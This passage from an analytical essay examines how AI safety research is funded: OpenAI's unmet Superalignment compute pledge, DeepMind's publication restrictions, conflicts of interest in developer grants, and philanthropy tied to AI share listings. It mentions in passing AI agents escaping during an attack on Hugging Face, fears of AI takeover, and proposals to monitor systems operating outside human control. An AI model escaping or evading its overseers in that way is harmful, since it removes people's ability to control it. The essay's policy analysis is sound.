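| Publication count | Posts and papers from three developers | A language model's reading of the title | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind |
| Staff estimate | Employees of four companies | Apparent full-time safety work | About 3% |
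| Anthropic's own estimate | One week of research computing | Best-effort labels | About 6% |

A safety budget would have to add salaries to the cost of computing, which none of these measures does. A team with 3 percent of a company's staff might run its experiments on 1 percent of the chips or on 10 percent. A figure in audited accounts or a share prospectus would be better evidence, provided the company explained what it had counted as safety. For now, it is reasonable to believe that safety is a small part of what developers do, but not to put a precise number on it or to rank the companies.

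### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. The company admitted that it had no solution to the problem. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to this. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and the team's allocation stayed far below a fifth. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. It did publish some work, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power prevented its more ambitious projects.

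The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth.

According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. If the pledge meant a fifth every year, OpenAI delivered between a twentieth and a tenth of what it promised. If it meant a small share at first and most of the total in the fourth year, the company was on schedule until it closed the team in the first year. Researchers have almost no way to hold a company to a pledge that can be read both ways.

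Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work at OpenAI, and Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after the failed removal, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

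OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither statement included the amount of computing power the team received.

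Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved its safety researchers into its wider research division so that they would no longer work apart from everyone else. If safety methods matter only when the people training models use them, it makes sense to seat safety researchers among those people. But a separate team has a budget that its members can defend and outsiders can ask about. Once the team is gone, the company can say that everyone works on safety, and nobody can easily check.

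### Topics, staff and papers

A company can weaken its own research without cancelling any of it, most simply by choosing topics that suit its products. Several current and former Google DeepMind employees described such a change to Fortune (2026). As Google tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratory focused more on improving and selling its Gemini models, and some researchers believed this was displacing open-ended, long-term science. They were talking about science in general, but safety work with no early use in a product faces the same pressure.

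Five months after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that the company reassigned the team's members to other teams, and that around half of its safety-focused staff had already left by that August. The researchers who stayed may have done good work in their new posts, but a long programme is hard to finish when the company can dissolve the group carrying it out.

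A company can also let its researchers finish a study and then withhold the findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the new rules, which included a six-month delay for certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Many outlets repeated these claims, but all of them relied on the Financial Times report.

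Some secrecy is sensible. Publishing every way of making a model stronger would help DeepMind's rivals and perhaps speed up the race that worries Hinton. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling allegation. Researchers said that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and regulators would want to see both kinds of result, and neither would show rivals how to build a stronger model.

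OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research team, which Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he wrote that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which cites an investigation by WIRED. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as its AI saving users 40 to 60 minutes a day. When Brundage left in 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

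OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also an actor in the world and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes.

Neither the denial nor the accusations settle the matter, because a company with more economists could still publish fewer unwelcome papers, and outsiders cannot see the drafts. Kwon's message is revealing, though, because a company that feels responsible for the effects of its findings has a reason to manage them that a university department lacks. The dispute is also about AI's effects on employment, which economists can study without access to a model's internals. The usual argument for in-house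 research is therefore weak here, although a developer has unusually good records of how people use its products.

Not all developers hide bad news about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a great deal of office work, and a White House adviser accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. But such warnings are voluntary, so a chief executive can stop giving them, and the public has no right to the research behind them.

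The oil industry offers a much better documented case, because historians have compared a company's private forecasts with what happened. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) found that Exxon's scientists predicted global warming correctly, and that by the 1980s the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause. The team started with more than 100 company reports and found 12 documents with climate projections, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the statistical test. On average, they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were at least as good as those of independent academic and government scientists.

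So the company's money did not spoil the forecasts. But Geoffrey Supran, the study's lead author, said that Exxon had publicly exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when, or whether, people would be able to measure the warming they had caused. His comments appear in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*.

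Exxon did not keep all of this research secret. According to the full paper, the company predicted warming correctly "in private and academic circles". University and government scientists were making the same forecasts with their own data, so the world could learn about climate change without Exxon. But if an AI developer finds a dangerous pattern inside an unreleased model, outsiders may have no way to discover it independently, because they can't examine the model. Withholding a result that depends on a developer's access could therefore do more harm than Exxon's secrecy did.

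### Whether safety researchers should leave

Irving told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, and he also thinks well of independent nonprofits. His main reason is that companies already employ a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a place with few. For example, if a company had 100 safety researchers and a government team had 10, one researcher moving to the government would shrink the company's team by 1 percent and grow the government's by 10 percent.

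Irving thinks researchers resist this reasoning because each sees a project that nobody else is pursuing. If they saw themselves as having broad knowledge of safety, they would realize that they could advise a government on many questions, and that their old employer would probably take up some of the work they left. At the AI Security Institute, he found that other governments sometimes listened only to a government. They paid more attention to independent groups' findings when the institute presented those findings alongside its own research. Irving has an interest in the argument, since Resolution is hiring, but he has also worked on both sides.

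He concedes that it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies at once, but his claim is about the next person to leave. That claim also depends on how many researchers the companies need. A few hundred safety staff at four companies, or even two or three times as many, is not obviously more than enough for an unsolved problem.

Irving expects a company to fill at least part of the gap when a researcher leaves. A better reply is that OpenAI closed Sutskever and Leike's team when they left. If Kahn's sources are right, Sutskever had mattered less for his own experiments than for his ability to get chips for other people's. A calculation that treats researchers as interchangeable leaves out this kind of influence. A company may lose a whole programme when somebody who can win an argument with the chief executive leaves, even if losing the next junior researcher may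 have very little effect.

Irving describes another effect that counts against his advice. He suspects that the companies' researchers have come to trust more than he does that good behaviour will carry over to stronger models, partly through what he calls "evaporative cooling", in which the people with the most doubts leave. If those who share his doubts follow his advice, more confident researchers will be the ones still there when the company decides whether to train the next model.

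## The case against depending on developers' money

A researcher who leaves a developer for a university may still depend on the developer's grants. Critics fear that researchers who need another grant will avoid conclusions that could jeopardize it, even if nobody asks them to. Some also think that paying for research lets a developer look responsible while it continues work it ought to slow or stop. Others worry less about any single grant than about an industry rich enough to decide what a whole field studies.

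### Needing the next grant

Suppose a university laboratory runs on a $2 million grant from a developer and has an 80 percent chance of renewing it. The laboratory finds a serious flaw in the developer's model, and its director guesses that publishing would cut that chance to 60 percent. Publishing would then cost the laboratory an expected $400,000, though nobody at the company has made a threat or seen the draft. The director may well publish anyway, but she may also pick a safer subject for the next project, which would leave no suppressed paper for anyone to find. The company might welcome the finding, but her choice depends on how she expects it to react.

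Many researchers have been in a position to make this calculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. It also cites *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues do not claim that these people censor themselves, and their evidence shows only that many face the temptation.

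Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in an article that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting far-reaching AI rules. According to Casper and colleagues, five of them had ties to companies that such rules might affect, including Meta, and the article did not disclose those ties. The researchers later added a note that several of them had other affiliations, but did not say what those were.

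Companies sometimes tie money to a promise not to criticize them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo was an employee, but a grant contract could contain a similar clause. People who accept such terms have promised not to disparage the company, so the public is more likely to hear criticism from those who refuse.

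In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for avoiding this kind of dependence. They interviewed 14 specialists and proposed an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It would need about $50 million for its first two or three years, mainly from philanthropic foundations with no ties to the developers it monitored. It would need to be as cautious about company money routed through an intermediary foundation or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donor recommends the grants) as about a direct payment.

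Bollinger and colleagues would still accept computing power, model access and staff on loan from developers, under agreements that gave the companies no influence over priorities or publication. They worry most about computing power, because a monitor that runs on a developer's chips is badly placed to judge that developer.

This body's work would count as oversight, because its job would be to find out whether developers had lost control of their systems. The argument for refusing company money is weaker for research that doesn't judge the donor. A developer has little to fear from a study of how two governments could inspect each other's data centres, but it may care a great deal about a study of flaws in its own models.

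Refusing developers' money does not end researchers' dependence on them. The AI industry often controls the data that researchers need. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that in most global scientific problems, the industry facing regulation does not have this control. A scientist on a government salary who studies the inside of a developer's model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, because it can withdraw her access.

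Other funders create dependence too. Bollinger and colleagues concede that foundations are not accountable to voters, can change their priorities suddenly, and are concentrated in the United States and Britain. A foundation may have less at stake in a particular finding than a developer whose product it would hurt, but researchers who need the foundation's money will still notice what it likes.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a field that depends on developers' money than against one that gets only some of its funding from them. If the developer supplied only $400,000 of the laboratory's $2 million, the same fall in the chance of renewal would cost the laboratory an expected $80,000, and losing the grant would not force it to close.

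### Research as a substitute for stopping

Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare big technology companies with the tobacco industry, describe academic funding as a way for a company to present itself as socially responsible. For people who want AI development to stop, the danger is that legislators under pressure to restrain a developer could point to its research grants and conclude that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

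Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that both companies then used the attention to highlight their own safety efforts. Kokotajlo, who now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation and had advised Coxon before he resigned, told the agency that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will". He was speaking about their public warnings rather than research grants, but a grant could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, because it is harder to dismiss than a speech.

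Research can also become a reason to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how industries facing regulation have repeatedly called for more evidence before any action. They argue that uncertainty may justify postponing rules about what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register models or report accidents, because those rules produce the missing information. On this view, a government can pay for research and regulate at the same time, so a company that offers research in place of such rules is presenting a false choice.

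The harm from substitution depends on what the research achieves and how far it lowers the chance of a halt. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if development continues and 5 percent if governments halt it, and a halt has a 10 percent chance of happening. The overall risk is then 18.5 percent. A research programme that cuts the risk of continuing from 20 to 19 percent lowers the overall risk unless it pushes the chance of a halt below about 3.6 percent. But a token programme that cuts the risk of continuing only to 19.9 percent raises the overall risk if it lowers the chance of a halt even to 9.3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that critics should worry most about small grants with a lot of publicity.

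Anyone who thinks a halt is impossible has much less reason to worry that research will substitute for one. Hinton was close to that position in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and asked for "a lot of resources" to work out what people could do about the danger. By autumn 2026, in an interview published as NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he was saying that people would be "very foolish to develop superintelligence" before they had a good idea how to control it. He also said that "a lot of money" should go into finding out whether people can create AIs that will always like people more than they like themselves. On this later view, development should wait until the research succeeds, so the research cannot replace a halt.

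The companies can reply that they do slow down. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. This is evidence that a developer that talks about safety will sometimes stop. But OpenAI chose to pause and can choose when to resume, and supporters of a ban want to take that choice away from developers.

### Hinton's distrust of company leaders

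Hinton does not expect the companies to make such choices well. He told the Guardian in autumn 2026 that he believed Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and did not care about them. "They'd rather have the money," he said, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. He also said that he did not trust Altman at all and found it extremely worrying that Altman ran one of the leading companies, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reported. In September, Altman had insisted that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing.

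Hinton has made an exception to his distrust for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ calls out tech giants for downplaying risks* (2025), he said Hassabis understood the risks and really wanted to do something about them. But a funding arrangement that works well under one chief executive may not survive the next. Hinton also told NDTV that companies claim to want regulation but generally oppose any particular regulation someone suggests, which is a complaint about their actions rather than their leaders' feelings.

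People who share this distrust can still want the companies to pay, just as a court can order a careless driver to pay for the damage without trusting him to drive. Trust matters only for the decisions the payer keeps, such as whether to go on paying, what to study and whether to publish. The compulsory share of computing that Hinton has suggested would take the first of these decisions away from the companies.

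The requirement Hinton proposed would still leave the other decisions with the companies, so his view of their leaders' motives is a better argument for making them fund outside research than for the requirement itself.

OpenAI's treatment of its 20 percent computing pledge is better evidence for distrust than a judgement of Altman's character. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what former insiders say it delivered, but nobody can check what Altman privately cares about.

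Hinton would prefer to control releases by requiring companies to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Under this rule too, companies would presumably pay for the evidence, but somebody else would judge it. As a warning, he cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and said that suing the manufacturer afterwards was not the right way to deal with it.

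### Who decides what the field studies

A donor can shape a field without changing any results. If a developer pays for forty doctoral students to study deception by AI agents, and nobody pays for students to study surveillance, every thesis may be honest and useful. But a decade later, far more professors, reviewers and government advisers will know about deception than about surveillance. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that big technology companies can influence the questions individual scientists ask and the decisions of the universities they fund. They also say that funding helps a company find receptive academics it can use.

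Much of the field already depends on industry. Companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also claims that their dominance has begun to affect what safety researchers investigate. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by big technology companies are cited more often, although better-equipped researchers might be cited more often whoever funded them.

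Some critics think the industry's influence favours distant dangers over present ones. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. She thinks talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for the industry than questions about surveillance, warfare or the environmental effects of data centres.

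Others suspect a financial motive. NDTV reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks company leaders may be using doomsday theories to raise their valuations before they sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest companies were using safety to keep out smaller competitors. If these critics are right, research on living with superintelligent AI is partly advertising for the companies, and a fund for it would spread their message further.

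Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to such theories in October 2026. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also shows that company leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he warned of an arms race in which developers would neglect safety.

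The history is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction to sell their products. Marketing also does not easily explain people such as Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned. So a developer's interest in coexistence research does not show that the subject is a distraction. The survey also supports Hinton's complaint that too little of this research is being done.

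None of this shows that developers' money is harmless. Amodei may have been sincere both in 2013 and now, and his company could still prefer research that allows it to keep building. Most of the survey's academics were unaffiliated with companies, but a professor with no company post can still hold a company grant, as many of the computer scientists in Abdalla and Abdalla's study did. Alexander even counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google for over a decade before he resigned in 2023. The argument also doesn't fully answer Shoker, because one real danger can crowd out another even if nobody intends it.

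It is less clear whether this funding takes resources from research on present harms. If a company would otherwise have spent the money on advertising, a grant takes nothing from research on surveillance, unless it also draws away the people who would have done that research. Present and future harms are also hard to separate. The Associated Press lists uncontrolled hacking by AI among the problems that talk of extinction draws attention from, while Hinton treats the attack on Hugging Face as an early warning of the takeover he fears. A study of how the agents in that attack escaped would serve both concerns.

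Even without developers' money, the field would not be neutral. Casper and colleagues note that researchers neglect some harms because those harms are hard to measure. For example, it is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, but much harder to find the subtler prejudice that remains in its choice of words. They also note that researchers come largely from a few countries, which leaves them poorly placed to notice how AI might affect divisions of caste or religion in India. Bollinger and colleagues make a similar point about philanthropists who care about AI safety, whose own assumptions about the risks could shape what a monitoring body looks for.

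Critics within the field can also struggle to be heard for other reasons. One participant interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against research from traditional universities. Another, a policy manager at a nonprofit, considers universities more neutral than companies and so pays for student fellowships there. A fund free of company control could still miss much of the criticism it needed if it paid only people the AI safety community already respected.

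### What the critics would accept instead

Bollinger and colleagues want several kinds of funder, a limit on the share that any one donor or region can supply, and someone with the power to enforce that limit. They would add government money through international bodies so that no single country controlled the monitor. By their reasoning, a foundation whose wealth depends on a developer's shares, as the OpenAI Foundation's largely does, would not be independent.

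Casper and colleagues put more weight on public institutions and legal duties than on gifts. They propose government institutes that study AI risks, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement for developers to have outsiders assess the risks of their most advanced systems. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, including the European Union, the United States and China, and found that none fully required such assessments. Such a law could give researchers information that they would otherwise get only if a company chose to share it.

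A levy on developers would suit critics who object more to the donor's influence than to the source of the money. Developers would also get less credit for paying a levy than for making a gift. But if the research budget were a fixed share of developers' revenue, researchers would lose funding whenever AI development slowed, which would give them a reason to oppose a halt. Public grants from general taxation would avoid this, although a government that wants its own companies to win the AI race might also favour certain conclusions.

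Grants cannot give supporters of a pause or a ban what they want. Constantin reports that the October 2026 letter Hinton signed asks for less than a ban, calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Even under a full halt, somebody would have to pay for research. If development could restart only once people knew how to control superintelligent AI, developers would badly want researchers to conclude that this condition had been met, so it would be even more important that those researchers did not need the developers' money.

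## Whether other funders could supply as much as the companies

Researchers who turn down developers' money need another funder. Hinton thinks philanthropists already pay for most AI safety work, which he considers a problem. In January 2026 he said that 99 percent of corporate investment goes to making AI models smarter and 1 percent goes to safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026).

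His two claims are hard to reconcile if they cover all safety research. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One percent of that would be $160 million from one company, not counting salaries. Epoch also expects the industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. One percent of that would be about $10 billion, far more than any philanthropist is known to give to AI safety.

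Hinton is more likely to be right about outside research. His own funding is an example, since the university was announcing a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support him as an ambassador for AI safety. The companies could easily be the main funders of safety research as a whole while philanthropists remain the main funders of outside research.

### What three kinds of team would cost

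Suppose four mathematicians want to work out what a weaker system can guarantee about a stronger one it supervises. At $250,000 each for salary, benefits and office space, the group costs $1 million a year and needs hardly any computing. A university can often cover part of this because it already pays its professors. Public and charitable grants also reach this size. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000 ($600,000), which would fund the four mathematicians for about seven months.

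A team that runs experiments on mid-sized models also has to rent chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If that growth was steady, $16 billion comes to about $15,000 per chip for the year, or less than $2 an hour. A small customer would probably pay more. At $3 an hour, running 100 chips all year would cost $2.6 million. Ten staff at $300,000 each would bring the team's budget to $5.6 million.

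Few university departments could find that much themselves, but a large philanthropy can. Coefficient Giving, whose money has come mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $36 million to the safety group Redwood Research in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That would fund the ten-person team for more than six years. Some experiments are also much cheaper than this budget implies. For example, each attempt by Anthropic's automated researchers used one chip for half an hour.

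A team that studies the newest models might employ 30 people at $400,000 each and keep 2,000 chips running, at a total cost of about $65 million a year. A philanthropy of Coefficient's size could afford one or two such teams, but a university would need funding from a donor or a government. Money alone would not be enough, because the team would still need permission from a developer to examine its model.

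These budgets are illustrative, and a team that competes with developers for staff would pay more. But doubling every salary would raise the three totals to $2 million, $8.6 million and about $77 million, which would not greatly change which funders could afford them.

Outsiders would need much more money to build and study a model that rivals the newest ones. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another. Hinton has suggested that companies give a third of their computing to safety. For OpenAI, that would be almost $17 billion of the $50 billion its president testified it would spend on computing in 2026. Only the industry or a wealthy government could pay for a programme of that size.

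### The sums side by side

Anthropic published its accounts when it prepared to go public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion, or about $122 million a day. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year.

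Coefficient directed over $1 billion to its causes in 2025, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026). Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Both totals include global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would be worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

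| Source of money | Date or period | Amount | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Money received | The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI's revenue | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Annualised rate | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI's cloud computing | 2025 | $16 billion | Reported spending | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing | 2026 | $50 billion | Plan | Epoch AI |
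| Industry's capital spending on AI | 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | Projected annual rate | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's purchases and leases | Total in November 2026 filing | $895 billion | Commitment | The Tech Portal |
| The Alignment Project (governments, companies and philanthropies) | First round, from 2025 | Over £27 million | Grants awarded | UK AI Security Institute |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2025 | Over $1 billion | Money directed | Berger |
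| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2026 | $2 billion | Projection | Smith |
| Coefficient's grant to Redwood | November 2025 | $36 million | Grant awarded | Smith |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | 2026 | $1 billion | Pledge | WTOP News |
| Anthropic's founders, all causes | November 2026 | $112 billion | Pledge, at the $83 share price | KSL |
| New donors enriched by AI, all causes | Each year after both companies list | About $40 billion | Projection | Smith |
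| OpenAI's gift to The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Commitment | Business Today |

The table understates what governments contribute. The Alignment Project is a single fund, and some of its money came from companies and philanthropists. Governments also support AI safety through ordinary research grants and through institutes with their own staff. The British institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, not including computing.

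OpenAI's $7.5 million gift equals a little over three hours of revenue at its annualised rate for 2025. Coefficient's grant to Redwood was almost five times as large. The Alignment Project's entire first round, roughly $36 million, equals about seven hours of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. But even if Coefficient stopped its work on malaria and farm animals and spent its entire $2 billion on AI safety, that would be only 4 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

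A company can have high revenue and still have no money to spare. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language report relaying the Financial Times. Much of the money developers spend comes from investors who expect a return. Still, a company that can raise $50 billion for computing could spend a thousandth of that on outside research. That would be $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's first round.

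### Berger's $40 billion projection

Berger told Smith that donors made rich by AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He based the estimate on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated that the listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors spent 10 percent of those assets each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. He compared the $40 billion to four or five Gates Foundations. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports, so the new money would add about 6.5 percent.

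Others have suggested higher and lower figures. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, gives Ransohoff's range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Geneva Global, a philanthropy consultancy, expects in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* that the rate of spending will end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling". American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $18.5 billion on assets of $370 billion.

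Only part of this would go to AI safety. Employees at AI companies also care about other causes, and Fortune describes informal dinners at OpenAI and elsewhere where campaigners discussed factory farming with them. A rough estimate for AI safety is therefore:

new philanthropic assets × share spent each year × share given to AI safety

If donors spent 10 percent of the $370 billion in assets each year and gave 5 percent of that spending to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year. If the assets were worth half as much, donors spent 5 percent of them, and 2 percent of the spending went to safety, it would receive $185 million. Even the lower figure would pay for more than thirty of the ten-person teams, so Berger could be right that philanthropy can pay for a lot more outside research even if the actual total is far lower than Berger expects.

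Only one of the two listings has taken place. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A month after Anthropic's listing, World Journal reported that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having first sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

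Most of Anthropic's donors cannot give much yet either. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the restrictions on the founders can last up to a year, with some exceptions. Before the listing, the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright told Spear's that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed". The founders' pledge is large, but it will not fund researchers until someone turns it into grants.

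### Philanthropy that depends on AI share prices

Once a founder gives shares to an independent foundation, the foundation owns them and decides how to spend the proceeds. If a grantee criticises the developer's model, the developer cannot take the money back. This is an advantage over a company grant, which the company can decline to renew. Personal ties may remain even without legal control. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

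A foundation that keeps a developer's shares also loses money when the developer does. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $8 billion in one developer's shares, and pays for a study that finds a serious flaw in the developer's model. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the foundation loses $800 million. If it spends 10 percent of its assets each year, its grants shrink by $80 million a year. If it had sold all but $200 million of the shares before the fall, it would have lost $20 million, and its grants would have shrunk by $2 million a year. So a foundation can remove most of this conflict of interest by selling shares, at least once the restrictions on sales have ended.

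In Anthropic's first week on the stock market, its shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 to $81.91 at the close on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The fall reduced the value of the founders' pledge from about $150 billion to about $110 billion. The difference is roughly a year of the giving that Berger projected from both companies' donors.

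Larger falls are common. The investment firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest share offerings ever and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion.

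Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading developers is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. That may be true of the growth Berger expects, but it overstates how much funding has depended on those valuations so far. A year before Anthropic listed, Coefficient gave Redwood its $36 million, and most of Coefficient's money has come from a fortune that began with Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than her and Moskovitz supplied over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025, or up to a fifth of the total.

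Tuna and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson said they had moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But the nonprofit will have less to give if it holds the shares and their price falls.

Direct grants from developers face the same risk, and probably more of it. If investors lost confidence in AI, OpenAI would have to cut its spending, and it could cancel a university grant more easily than a contract for chips. A foundation that had already sold its shares would still have the cash. The worst case for either kind of funding is an AI accident that makes share prices collapse, because research money would then shrink just when people most wanted to know what had gone wrong. Public grants would be safer, although a severe crash would also reduce tax revenue.

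### What more money cannot quickly buy

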